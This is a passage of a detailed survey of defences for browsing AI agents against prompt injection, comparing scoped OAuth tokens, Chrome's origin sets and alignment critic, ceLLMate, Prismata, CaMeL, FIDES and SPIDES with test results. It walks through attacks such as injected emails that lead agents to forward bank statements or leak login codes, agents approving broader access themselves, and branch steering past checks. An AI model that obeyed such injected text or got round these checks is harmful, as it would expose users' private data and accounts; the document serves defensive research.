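The draft by Kasselman and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division, Okta and three other companies, is the most detailed of these. An agent usually starts with a request in ordinary language, but the draft leaves out the difficult step of working out which permissions that request calls for. It places this step in planning, before the agent asks for access, and treats the method as out of scope.

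### Missing interfaces and hasty approvals

The most basic obstacle to giving a browsing agent narrower authority is that the website has to support it. People use browsing agents partly because the agents work on sites that have no API for the task. South notes that an agent that clicks through a website bypasses the controls companies have built into their APIs. A small shop may have only a page for order 17 and a login cookie, so no credential standard helps the user until the shop supports it.

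Even a shop with an API may offer only coarse scopes, so a developer who needs one delivery date may have to request read access to all orders. This is still far better than giving the agent the user's cookies, since the agent can't buy or change anything. But an attacker who controls the agent could learn about a pregnancy or an illness from the purchase history.

Finer permissions also require the user to make more decisions. South gives the example of an advertising analyst who asks an agent to shift a budget toward the adverts that attract the most clicks. The agent might make hundreds of changes in a few seconds. If each one needed approval, the analyst would soon approve them without reading them.

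IETF's *OAuth Scope Aggregation* (2026) proposes combining the permissions for a multi-step workflow into a single request, which spares the user many interruptions. But the user then approves everything before the agent has read any pages, so the request may include permissions that the agent turns out not to need.

South discusses two other remedies. The user could approve a goal, such as booking travel for a conference, and software could translate it into narrow permissions. This relies on an accurate translation. Or a server could allow routine requests automatically and ask the user only about unusual ones, but an attacker would then try to make the harmful request look routine.

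Kasselman and colleagues insist that when a server asks the user for approval, a click in the agent's own interface doesn't count as authorization. They say the authorization server should contact the user directly, for instance through a phone app, and issue a token only after the user agrees. A hijacked agent in the browser can't press a button on the phone. They concede that the existing protocol for such requests doesn't fit well when an agent needs confirmation mid-task.

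A narrow credential also can't prevent misuse of the actions it permits. If a user lets an agent reply to customers' emails, an injection can make it send a customer a fraudulent payment link. The mail server accepts the message because the token is valid and the action is permitted. The user could restrict the recipients or the number of messages, but an agent allowed to write replies can still write a harmful one. Reading private data and sending it to an attacker can likewise be two permitted actions, each with its own valid token.

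### When the agent keeps the cookies

If the agent has a narrow token for the shop and the shop's login cookie as well, the token adds almost no protection. An agent's authority is everything it can do by any route. Let T be the set of actions that the token permits and C the set that the cookie permits. The agent can do anything in T ∪ C. The customer can normally do on the website whatever the token allows, so T is a subset of C, and

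T ∪ C = C

The narrow token doesn't reduce the agent's authority if the agent can still use the user's logged-in session. A hijacked agent that can't redirect the parcel through the API can open the order page and do it there. The token may still help incidentally, because an agent that gets the date from the API has less reason to open a page that contains an injection. But a malicious comment on another site could still send the agent to the order page.

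The cookies may let the agent broaden the scope of its own token. In OAuth, the user approves access in a browser. If the agent controls that browser and the user is already logged in to the authorization server, the agent may be able to request a broader scope and click the approval button itself. In Hossen's tests, agents approved access for another company on this kind of screen. An authorization server can guard against this by requiring the user to approve on their phone or log in with a fingerprint each time software asks for more access.

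A narrow token therefore helps only if the user keeps the agent away from the full session. The agent could run in a separate browser that isn't logged in to the shop and get the delivery date only through the API. The user can decide this for each site. If the shop and the calendar accept scoped credentials but the airline doesn't, the user can log in to only the airline in the agent's browser. A hijacked agent would then have the user's full authority at the airline but not at the other two.

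The exception is the user's mailbox. An agent that can read the user's mail could have the shop send a login code or password reset there and use it to obtain a complete session, as in the attack on Comet. Even if the user had limited the agent to the date of order 17, the mail cookie would still give an attacker a way into the whole shop account.

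## Can the browser limit which sites an agent may read and act on?

A browser maker can restrict an agent without waiting for websites to offer scoped credentials. The browser loads every page the agent reads and performs every click it makes, so it can block pages and clicks unrelated to the task. For example, an agent looking up a delivery date could not open the user's mailbox, even if the user stayed logged in everywhere.

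Google announced a system of this kind for Chrome in December 2025, and academic researchers have built several others. Some restrict whole origins, while others restrict individual requests or parts of a page. In all of them, a person or a model has to decide what the task requires.

### Read-only and read-writable origins

Google calls its system Agent Origin Sets. In the design Parker describes, Chrome keeps two lists for each session: read-only origins, whose content the agent may read, and read-writable origins, where it may also click and type. Chrome doesn't give the model content from any other origin, even when it appears in a frame. If a news page contains an advertisement from an unlisted origin, the user sees the advertisement, but Chrome doesn't send it to the model.

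For the delivery-date task, the shop could be read-only and the calendar read-writable. The agent could then copy the date into the calendar but couldn't redirect the parcel or type into the shop's pages. The mailbox and the bank would be on neither list.

The ordinary same-origin check only compares two addresses, whatever the user's task. Origin sets depend on the task, so Google added a gating function that decides which origins are relevant. When the planner (the model that reads pages and chooses actions) tries to visit an origin that isn't yet readable, the gating function checks the request before Chrome adds the origin and opens the page. It also checks the move when a page itself sends the agent to a new origin. If the planner wrote the address, Chrome separately checks that the address is already known and public, because a made-up address could contain private data.

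The gating function receives no untrusted web content, so text on a page can't reach it directly. The planner may use pages the user has shared with it during the session, but it can't add an origin without the gating function's approval. For tools other than web pages, Google similarly separates calls that read from calls that write.

Within the permitted origins, a separate Google model called the User Alignment Critic checks a description of each action and vetoes the action if it doesn't serve the user's goal. The critic sends the reason for a veto to the planner, which tries another plan. After repeated failures, the planner can hand the task back to the user. The gating function for new origins is a variant of the critic.

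In an attack like the one on Comet, where the user asks for a summary of a Reddit page, the gating function should refuse Gmail as irrelevant to the task. The agent also can't post a reply on Reddit if the site is read-only. If Reddit is read-writable, the critic might still flag posting a login code as unrelated to summarizing a page.

Some steps also need the user's consent. Chrome asks before the agent opens any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as those of banks and medical services, or signs in with a saved password. According to Parker, the agent "will try to pause" before making a purchase or sending a message, which is a weaker safeguard because it depends on a model recognizing when to pause.

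### From 380 paths to two

If a user is logged in to 20 origins and the agent can read and act on all of them, it can carry data from any origin to any of the other 19. That makes 20 × 19 = 380 pairs of source and destination.

With r read-only origins and w read-writable ones, data can start at any of the r + w origins and end at any read-writable origin other than the one it came from. The number of cross-origin paths is

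w × (r + w − 1)

Two read-only origins and one read-writable origin leave 1 × (2 + 1 − 1) = 2 paths.

This is a large reduction, but the count covers only data that the agent types or submits. Opening a page also sends a request to its server, so an agent could leak a short secret to a read-only origin through its choice of links. All six ordered pairs among the three origins can therefore carry a little data. The count also weights all paths equally, although one path from a mailbox to a public forum is worse than dozens between news sites. And it leaves out attacks in which a stranger's text and the harmful action are on the same origin.

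### What Google has shipped

Parker acknowledged that the simpler first version tracked only the read-writable set. If all three origins in the example have to go into one set, there are six paths instead of two. Google planned to adjust the design after seeing how the limits affected users' tasks, and it offers up to $20,000 to researchers who breach the security boundaries.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Gemini in Chrome early in 2026, weeks after the announcement, and found that it could still read frames from other origins, as one would expect from a version with no read-only list. But the users in these tests asked about a page they had open, so Chrome may have treated everything on it as shared with the agent.

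Chromium (2025) publishes the code that decides whether the agent may go to a new page. In one version, the check works roughly like this:

1. An employer's policy or a built-in safety list can allow or block the move at once.
2. Otherwise, a move within the same origin goes ahead.
3. If the destination is a different origin, Chrome looks it up in a list of sensitive sites. It can ask the user about a sensitive site, unless the user has already approved it.
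4. If the site isn't sensitive, the move goes ahead when the agent has used that origin before or Google's server has told the agent to use it.
5. For any other new origin, Chrome can ask the server or the user to confirm.

The confirmation in step 5 is off by default in Chromium, so an agent can open an unfamiliar site that isn't on the sensitive list without any further check by this code. A "dark launch" setting, also off by default, makes Chrome query the server and record the response, but continue even if the response is no. Google could use this to measure how often the gate would interrupt legitimate tasks before enforcing it.

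The browser's code can support a stricter gate than these defaults apply. The restrictions for a particular user may also differ from the defaults, because Google can change such settings for groups of users through field trials, and its servers may check an origin before they tell the agent to go there.

Google has meanwhile made the agent available to more people. *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that paying subscribers in India can use it on computers and Android phones. The agent can fill in forms and put together grocery orders, but users have to approve sensitive actions.

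### Limiting requests instead of sites

Permission to act on an origin covers many actions, so an agent allowed to comment on a coding site is also allowed to delete the user's projects there. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) try to separate such actions in *ceLLMate* by checking the requests the browser sends.

Meng and colleagues chose to limit requests rather than clicks because a click at the same point on the screen may open an email or delete it, depending on what the page shows there. An agent can also reach the same page in many ways. When they stopped an agent from opening the discussion site Hacker News directly, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. But whichever route the agent takes, adding a login key to a GitLab account ends in the same kind of POST request to the same address.

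ceLLMate needs a description of what each request does, which Meng and colleagues call an agent sitemap. For Amazon, it might list one request as "ViewCart" and another as "PlaceOrder". The website's developers would normally write the sitemap and publish it on the site. They or another trusted party, such as an employer's administrator, would also write policies that allow or forbid these actions, perhaps under a condition.

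Suppose the user asks an agent to check out their Amazon cart if it costs less than $50:

1. A language model reads the request and predicts that the agent needs amazon.com.
2. The model looks through Amazon's policies and picks the smallest set that covers the task. Here, that means viewing the cart and placing an order of up to $50.
3. The user sees the permissions and the $50 limit, and can correct them before approving.
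4. A browser extension then checks every request in the agent's session and blocks those that the policy doesn't allow.

The model in the first two steps reads only the user's request and the policies, so a web page can't influence it. After the user approves the permissions, only the user can change them.

An agent limited to $50 per order could place two $49 orders, so ceLLMate can also count requests and allow only one. If the cart's total appears on the page but not in the request, the extension reads it from the page. It must then make sure the total is current, since an agent might change a quantity and check out before the page shows the new price.

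Meng and colleagues tested how well models choose permissions for 209 tasks on shopping, travel and coding sites. The three models, all from 2025, picked exactly the right set at least 94 per cent of the time in each category. Some mistakes would only stop the agent from finishing, as when a model permitted creating a list but not renaming it. Others gave the agent more access than the task required. In one case, a model confused a wishlist with a shopping cart.

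Meng and colleagues tested ceLLMate's blocking separately on GitLab, using a benchmark called WASP. The benchmark's injections seldom worked on recent models, so a low success rate would have been weak evidence that the sandbox worked. They therefore replaced the hijacked agent with 12 scripts that each attempted one of the benchmark's attacks directly, such as deleting projects, stealing access tokens or adding the attacker as a collaborator. The user's task was to comment on an issue or upvote it, so the policy allowed only reading and writing issues, and ceLLMate blocked all 12 attacks. This is good evidence that the protection doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but the test covered only one website, and every attack needed an action the policy forbade.

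ceLLMate slowed browsing only slightly. A series of 11 page visits took 13.9 seconds without it and between 14.9 and 16.0 seconds with it, depending on the size of the sitemap. The extension used about 25 megabytes of memory. The larger burden is on website developers, who would have to update the sitemap whenever the site's requests changed. Meng and colleagues wrote their GitLab sitemap, which has 51 entries, by hand. If the sitemap misses an action, the user is no safer than before. ceLLMate also doesn't check messages sent through WebSockets, a technology for live updates.

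Meng and colleagues contrast their detailed policies with Google's two levels of access, but Google's design is easier to deploy because it doesn't require website owners to do anything.

### Limiting what a page offers the agent

*Prismata* (Villa et al., 2026) also avoids relying on website owners. It focuses on attacks in which a stranger posts text on an honest site and uses the site's features to do harm. Villa and colleagues call this cross-site prompting, by analogy with cross-site scripting. In their example, a user asks an agent to order a bow tie, and a product review contains an instruction to reply with the user's credit card details.

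A defence has to decide which buttons, links and fields the agent needs, but a model that reads the whole page to decide this will also read any malicious review on it. Villa and colleagues' system asks a model whether the user's task needs each element. The model sees only the task, the element's own text and the chain of larger elements that contain it, such as a panel, a menu and the page itself. A review elsewhere on the page isn't part of this chain, so it can't affect the decision.

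In a sample of more than 1,500 popular websites, only 1.2 per cent of over 90,000 pieces of untrusted content lay on such a chain. For these, the system reads the page from the outside in. When it finds a heading such as "Reviews", it marks everything underneath as untrusted before showing the model any of it. The browser then either removes that content or lets the agent read it but not click anything inside it. About 0.1 per cent of the sampled chains remained exposed because they had no such heading.

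Across the main attacks that Villa and colleagues tested, the system cut the success rate from 85.5 to 0.7 per cent. The agent completed 26.6 per cent of ordinary tasks with the system on and 29.9 per cent with it off. Both completion rates are low, so the test is better evidence of whether the system blocks attacks than of how it would affect a capable agent on long tasks. The system also handles only text, so it can't be used with agents that work from screenshots.

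### Separate profiles

A much simpler limit is a separate browser profile for the agent, like Brave's. The user chooses which accounts to sign in to in that profile, so no model has to judge relevance and websites don't have to cooperate. Chromium's notes on the agent's code describe one agent service per profile, so Chrome users should also be able to keep the agent away from some accounts by signing in to them in a different profile.

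Unlike an origin set, a profile limits only which sites the agent is logged in to, not which sites it may visit. If the user signs in to the shop, the calendar and the airline in the agent's profile, the agent can carry data between any two of them, and from any of them to every other site on the web, including an attacker's. The logins also remain for the next task, even if that task needs only one of them.

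The table compares the four approaches in three difficult situations, assuming that each works as designed.

| Limit | Attacker's email in the user's webmail | Task that moves data between two sites | Injection that suggests a new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Origin Sets | No new origin to block, so the critic and the user have to catch it | Allowed, along with other data from the first site | Refused if the site seems irrelevant |
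| ceLLMate | Blocked if it needs an action the task doesn't | Allowed if the user named both sites | Refused unless the user approved the site at the start |
| Prismata | Blocked if it needs a button the task doesn't | Allowed if the task needs the buttons on both sites | Agent may reach the site but can't use buttons outside the task |
| Separate profile | No effect if the mailbox is logged in | Allowed if both sites are logged in | Agent can visit the site, but with only the profile's logins |

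### An email from the attacker

Suppose a user asks the agent to find an email from their dentist and confirm the appointment. An attacker has also sent the user an email with instructions for the agent to forward the latest bank statement. Both emails, the statement and the "Forward" button come from the mail provider's origin, so a rule based on origins can't block the attack without also blocking the user's request.

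Making the mailbox read-only would prevent the forwarding. But an agent usually has to click on a message to open it, and Google's design allows clicks only on read-writable origins. So the agent may get permission to send mail even for a task that only requires reading. Chrome then depends on the critic detecting that the recipient isn't the dentist, or on the user reading the confirmation request.

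Wang and colleagues' control asks the user to approve transfers between origins. *SPIDES* tested its social-network attack, in which the agent publishes the user's recovery email address, against this control. All 25 attempts succeeded without any request for approval, because the address never left the social network's origin.

ceLLMate would do better if the user had only asked for a summary of the inbox. It could allow the requests that open messages and block the ones that send them, even though both go to the same site. When the task is to send a reply, sending has to be allowed. The mail provider could offer a policy that restricts the recipients, much like the spending limit on Amazon, but ceLLMate doesn't check what a permitted message says. Meng and colleagues left WASP's attacks on Reddit out of their test for a related reason. Those attacks mostly consist of harmful comments, and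 posting a comment was what the user had asked for.

Villa and colleagues' system could remove the "Forward" button while leaving "Reply" in place. It doesn't protect against text that misleads the agent within its task, such as a fake review that persuades it to choose a worse bow tie. Such text can mislead people too, and limiting the agent's buttons can't solve the problem if the agent needs to read reviews and choose a product.

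### A task that needs two sites

Copying a delivery date from a shop to a calendar is a legitimate transfer between origins. Origin sets handle it well if the shop is read-only, because data can then move only from the shop to the calendar. But the permission covers everything the agent can read at the shop. The agent could also copy the user's address or the parcel's contents into the calendar, and the seller could instruct it to do so in text that it reads. If the agent has to click through the shop's menus to find the order, the shop becomes read-writable, and data can also move from the calendar to the shop.

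ceLLMate can narrow both ends, provided that the two sites publish policies. The agent might be able to view orders and create a calendar entry but not invite guests. The user has to name both sites in the request, which people don't always do. A request to "purchase a coffee maker", with no shop named, gets no access at all. When requests did name two or three sites, the models in Meng and colleagues' test identified all of them at least 99 per cent of the time.

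Neither system tracks the data itself. If the agent may write calendar entries, ceLLMate can't distinguish an entry containing the delivery date from one containing something the agent read in another tab. Labelling data inside the agent could make that distinction possible.

Asking the user about every transfer is safer in theory, but it interrupts tasks that require a transfer. In another *SPIDES* test, the agent had to carry a speaker's name to a second site to compare a discount with the regular price there. Wang and colleagues' control prompted for approval in all 25 runs, 33 times in total.

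### A new site that the attacker suggested

An injection can also send the agent to another site. In Hossen's test, the user asked only for a summary, but the note led agents to a consent screen. A gating function that takes the user's task into account could reasonably block the second site, because a summary doesn't require it. If the agent reached the consent screen anyway, Villa and colleagues' system should disable the approval button for the same reason.

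Broader tasks are harder to gate. Suppose the user asks the agent to deal with their unread email. One message, apparently from an airline, says that passengers must reconfirm their booking through a link. The planner submits a request to add the linked origin. Some such messages are genuine, so the gating function can't reject all of these requests without making the agent useless for this task.

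Google keeps web content away from the gating function to protect it from injections, but this also keeps the function from seeing evidence, such as a suspicious sender's address in the email. The function still has to judge the origin's name, and an attacker can register one that sounds right for an airline. The request also comes from the planner, which the attacker may already have influenced. Brave's warning that a hijacked model could produce output designed to fool its checker applies here too.

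ceLLMate avoids the problem by fixing the permissions before the agent reads anything. An injected link to an unapproved site doesn't work, however convincing the email is. A genuine link to the airline doesn't work either, unless the user stops to approve it. This suits errands whose sites the user can list beforehand, but not research or email, where the agent finds out along the way which sites it needs.

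With a separate profile, the agent can follow the link but isn't logged in to the airline's site unless the user signed in from that profile. It could still type whatever it has read in the mailbox into the linked site. If an attacker runs that site, they would then receive the booking number and perhaps the passport details from an earlier confirmation.

Chrome's code includes an option to ask the user to approve each new origin. The user may know whether they have a flight booked, but they would make a better decision if the request also showed that the link came from an unknown sender's email. To show this reliably, the browser would have to track where the planner got the address.

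## Can the agent's own handling of data keep sites apart?

An ordinary agent doesn't track where a piece of text, such as an address, came from, because text from every origin enters one context window. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) traces prompt injection to this lack of separation between inputs that deserve different levels of trust, a problem that training and filters don't fix.

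Information-flow control would supply the missing record. Software outside the model labels data by source or secrecy and blocks actions that would send it somewhere its label doesn't allow. Netscape's abandoned data tainting did something similar for scripts. Labels are harder to maintain when a language model handles the data, because if it reads two pages and writes a sentence, no one can reliably tell which page influenced the sentence. A cautious system therefore has to give the sentence the labels of both pages. Once the agent reads one untrusted page, everything it writes then counts as untrusted. The designs below try to avoid this by controlling what the model reads.

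### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer defined the strictest version of the goal, noninterference, in 1982. Let A(q, u) be the protected actions that an agent takes for the user's request q when an untrusted page contains the text u. The protected actions might be everything the agent does in the user's mailbox and calendar. Noninterference requires that

A(q, u) = A(q, u′)

for any two texts u and u′. In other words, changing an untrusted page should not change the protected actions that the agent takes elsewhere. Comet's assistant failed this test, because it opened the mailbox only when a Reddit comment told it to.

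The same idea applied to secrets requires that whatever an attacker can observe stay the same if the user's private data changes. Dongol (2026) explains in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* why this is too strict for a useful agent. Some users want an assistant that answers meeting requests with their free times, and those answers have to depend on the calendar. The first version is also too strict. If an agent copies an event date from a web page, a different date on the page should lead to a different calendar entry.

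Dongol therefore compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan under the same checks but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if an injection reveals only what the attacker could have learned from the reference agent. Suppose an email instructs the agent to send the user's free times. The attacker gains nothing, because a genuine meeting request would have produced the same reply. If the email also gets the agent to send a password reset code, that is a leak, because the reference agent would never send one.

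### Two models instead of one

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the agent's work between two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes data between them.

If the user asks for a summary of their latest email, the privileged model directs the controller to fetch the email, store it as $VAR1 and have $VAR1 summarized. The controller passes the email to the quarantined model, stores the summary as $VAR2 and shows it to the user. The privileged model receives only the variable names, so an instruction in the email can't reach it. Willison allowed one exception, for answers the controller can verify, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories.

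Willison called this solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants more complicated to build and less pleasant to use. It also has a security flaw, which researchers at Google DeepMind described two years later. In their example, the user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address and the document's name are in meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes may get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The injection never reaches the privileged model, but that model's plan still sends the document to the attacker.

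### CaMeL

The DeepMind researchers' answer was CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A planner, which is a model that sees only the user's request, writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
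2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model, which returns the fact in a set format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people or services that may read it. It also keeps track of which values came from which others.
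5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, its inputs and their tags, and allows or refuses the call.

CaMeL's developers call the tags capabilities, but the tags describe data and don't grant access, as the capabilities Miller and colleagues had in mind do. In the example with Bob, the address comes from the meeting notes, so its tag marks the source as untrusted. The policy can allow the email if the user already trusts the address, and otherwise ask the user.

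Nikolaou and colleagues add a check on the whole program before it runs, so that the agent doesn't get partway through a bad plan before being stopped. If some path through the program would, for example, send money to a recipient named in untrusted text, their software shows that path to the planner, which can write a new program.

### An event date from a web page

Suppose a user asks an agent to add the spring concert on a choir's website to their calendar. A stranger has left a comment on the page, telling AI agents to invite an outside address to the event and to paste the user's other appointments into the description. A CaMeL-style planner might write this program:

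```python
page = read_page("https://choir.example.org/spring")
date = ask_quarantined_model("When is the concert?", page, output=Date)
create_event(title="Spring concert", date=date, guests=[])
```

The table shows the labels and checks under a plausible set of policies.

| Step | Labels | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The planner writes the program | The user's request is trusted and public | The planner has read no web page |
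| The interpreter opens the page | The address is trusted and public | The address came from the user and contains nothing private, so the interpreter opens it |
| The quarantined model finds the date | The page is untrusted and public, and the date inherits both labels | The answer has to be a valid date |
| The interpreter creates the event | The title and the empty guest list are trusted, and the date is untrusted | The guest list has to be trusted but the date doesn't, so the interpreter creates the event |

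The stranger's comment reaches the quarantined model in the third step. Even if that model follows the comment's instructions, it can return only a date. The program has no step that reads the user's other appointments, and the planner fixed the guest list before the agent opened the page. If the user had asked the agent to invite everyone named on the page, the guest list would have carried the "untrusted" label, and the policy would have blocked the call or prompted the user.

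Labels for secrecy work in a similar way. When a program combines two pieces of data, x and y, the result may go only to those allowed to read both:

R(xy) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

Only the user and the calendar service might be allowed to read the user's appointments. The same restriction applies to a message that combines those appointments with text from the choir's page, so the agent can't submit it through the choir's contact form.

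### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses the same kinds of labels but lets the planner choose one tool call at a time instead of requiring a complete plan at the start. FIDES shows the planner each result unless the result's label is more restrictive than the label on the planner's context. It stores the more restricted results in variables, which the planner can use without seeing their contents.

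The planner can also look inside a variable. Its context then takes on the variable's label, and FIDES may block some later actions. One policy allows actions with serious consequences only if no untrusted data influenced them. Another allows data to go only to its permitted readers.

For the concert, the planner would store the page in a variable, have a quarantined model find the date and pass the result to the calendar, much as CaMeL does. FIDES handles conditions differently. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create an event if there is one. The planner has the quarantined model answer yes or no, then reads the answer. This lets untrusted data reach the planner, but only one bit of it, which can't spell out an instruction. FIDES therefore includes an answer's type in the answer's label, so that a policy can accept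 a bare yes or no where it would reject a sentence.

### Security and completed tasks

Both teams used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks tested while completing a comparable share of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, predicts that the remaining loss in performance will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. CaMeL's developers wrote that prompt injection isn't fully solved, because someone has to write and maintain the policies, and users may tire of approving actions.

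In Costa and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 152 times against a basic agent and 21 times against FIDES with its policies switched off. With the policies on, none succeeded. (AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three, but the researchers inspected these and found no real breach.) The checks were expensive, as the shares of tasks completed without an attack show:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
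|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The basic agent failed so many tasks because it read untrusted text directly, and the policies then blocked most of what it tried to do. Hiding that text in variables recovered some of the loss. Replacing GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1, which reasons better, raised FIDES's travel score from 41 to 68 per cent, so some of the failures came from GPT-4o's difficulty with the variables. The policies blocked other tasks by design, including several banking tasks that required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

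### Planning clicks without seeing the screen

In AgentDojo, creating a calendar event takes a single tool call with labelled inputs, but a browsing agent has to find the calendar's "New event" button, deal with any pop-up that covers it, and click. The effect of a click depends on what is on the screen, and CaMeL's planner isn't given the screen's contents because they include untrusted text.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program that anticipates what the screen might show. At each stage, the program uses a quarantined vision model to describe the screen, checks a guess such as "a cookie banner is visible", and follows one of the branches the planner wrote in advance. The average program had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. Programs often contained routines for common nuisances,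 such as cookie banners.

The researchers report that this design retained up to 57 per cent of the performance of frontier models, based on 109 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark with Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the computer. At least one of five programs worked for 62 of the tasks, but the first attempt worked for only 31. Reaching the higher number requires someone to pick out the program that works. This could be awkward on a live website, where a failed attempt may already have bought something.

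Their version of CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. A version based on FIDES completed a similar number of tasks but used 29.6 times as many tokens, because it sent the planner the full history at every step.

Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's policies on data because a click's coordinates don't show whether it should be allowed. An attacker couldn't add an action to the program but could influence which branch it took, which the researchers call branch steering. In one attack, an advertisement looked like a cookie banner. The program had a routine for closing such banners, so it clicked on the advertisement and opened the attacker's site. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code stopped only some of these attacks. Using a second model as a check was also unreliable, because it either missed attacks or rejected genuine banners.

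### Labels inside a web page

Later systems for browsers let the planner see the parts of a page that the website's owner wrote. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that replaces reviews, comments and advertisements with placeholders. The agent can see that a page has a review and ask a quarantined model about it, but the answer must be a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list. On ten test websites, agents completed about as many tasks as before, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. None of the strengthened attacks from the WASP benchmark succeeded.

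Someone has to write rules that mark the untrusted parts of each site. For GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit, the researchers needed only 15 to 30 rules per site. They also had a model write the rules from pages with all the text removed, so that an injection couldn't influence it. The model missed no untrusted groups of elements on Reddit but roughly a tenth of them on GitLab, and an injection can get in through any group it misses.

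*SPIDES* also labels secrets. Website owners mark each part of a page as trusted or untrusted and list the origins that may read it. The browser hides anything that would add a restriction to the agent's context. The agent can reveal the hidden content, but its context then takes on that restriction. In the attack that copies a user's recovery address into their public profile, the agent may still type the address, because the profile is on the same origin. But clicking "Save changes" acts on the user's account, and once untrusted text has influenced the agent, *SPIDES* forbids such actions unless the user approves.

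The researchers tested *SPIDES* on 56 attacks and 56 ordinary tasks across 28 imitation websites. In 50 of the attacks, they assumed the worst: as soon as an injected instruction reached the model, they replaced its next actions with the attacker's. No attack succeeded against *SPIDES*. Between 53 and 73 per cent succeeded against Wang and colleagues' control, which checks only transfers between origins. Ordinary tasks suffered much less than in the tests of FIDES:

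| Model | Tasks completed with no defence | Tasks completed with *SPIDES* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 67% |

Opus 5.5 did better with *SPIDES* because the defence hid passwords and phishing messages from the model. When the model could see them, its provider's safety filters had blocked some tasks. The improvement over FIDES isn't due to the design alone, since the models are far newer than GPT-4o and the websites are different.

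These results depend on two generous assumptions. The test websites labelled everything correctly, which real sites don't yet do, and the simulated user approved every harmless request and refused every harmful one. *SPIDES* required an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, and a real user would sometimes get one wrong.

*SPIDES* also lets private data go to any site if nothing untrusted influenced the agent, on the assumption that the user must have wanted the transfer. This rule wouldn't stop an agent from leaking a secret through its own mistake, as agents did in Shahriar and colleagues' experiment.

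### False answers and revealing choices

Labels can keep a stranger's text from changing the plan, but the agent may still use false information from that text. The comment on the choir's page could cause the quarantined model to return the wrong date for the concert. The policy would allow the answer because it is a valid date, and the user would miss the concert. A policy that required a trusted date would prevent this, but then the agent couldn't copy dates from the web.

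The consequences are worse when the false answer selects something for the agent to act on. Nikolić and colleagues describe an agent that has to find one item, such as a critical bug report, among several written by strangers. An attacker can get the quarantined model to answer "yes" for the wrong one. In the *SPIDES* tests, six attacks used false data of this kind instead of instructions, and 43 to 63 per cent of the attempts succeeded against Nikolić and colleagues' system, depending on the model. Nikolić and colleagues suggest checking all candidates at once and treating more than one match as a sign of tampering.

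Labels also don't stop an agent's choices from revealing private data that it never sends. If the user asks the agent to register them for every choir concert that falls on a free evening, each form contains only a name, which the choir may read, but the choir can also infer from each registration that the user is free that evening.

Dongol proved that an injection can exploit this even when every message passes its label check. In Dongol's example, the program sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers are public, so the check allows either. But the injection makes the answer depend on the user's private notes, so the attacker learns one bit about them. CaMeL has a strict mode that also labels values with the conditions that led to them, which should close this channel, though Dongol's proofs don't cover that mode. FIDES guarantees only that data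 won't leak directly. Costa and colleagues considered a guarantee that also covers indirect leaks impractical, because the agent could send almost nothing to a public place after reading a secret.

### When the page has to decide the plan

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls works whatever the data is. Copying the concert date is such a task. "Complete the tasks due today in my TODO app" isn't, because the planner has to read the list before it can choose its tools. They count only 5 per cent of AgentDojo's office tasks as data-dependent, but more than 40 per cent of the banking and Slack tasks.

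Much of browsing is like the TODO list. Someone who asks an agent to find a good hotel expects it to read reviews, follow links and change its plan along the way. CaMeL's planner could write branches for the likely cases, but not for a site it has no information about. Piet and colleagues propose giving planners a reliable description of what each website can do, but Nikolić and colleagues point out that somebody would have to build and maintain one for every site.

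The alternative is to let the agent read first and restrict it afterwards. Under one simple rule of this kind, the agent permanently loses every tool an injection could misuse when it first reads untrusted text. Dongol proved that this rule works, assuming that each injection triggers a single action and that the attacker can't observe timing. After reading the hotel reviews, an agent under this rule could not book a room. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) is less restrictive, letting a model that has read untrusted data keep using tools within the limits of its labels.

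When the user still has to approve a step, such as opening a link from an email, labels would let the browser show who sent the link and which private data the agent has already read.

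## What can websites do when an agent arrives in a user's session?

A bank or a shop can only decide how to treat the requests it receives, and usually nothing in them shows whether the customer or an agent clicked. It can't choose which agent its customers use, or control how well that agent keeps one site's text apart from another's.

### Why the clicks look the same

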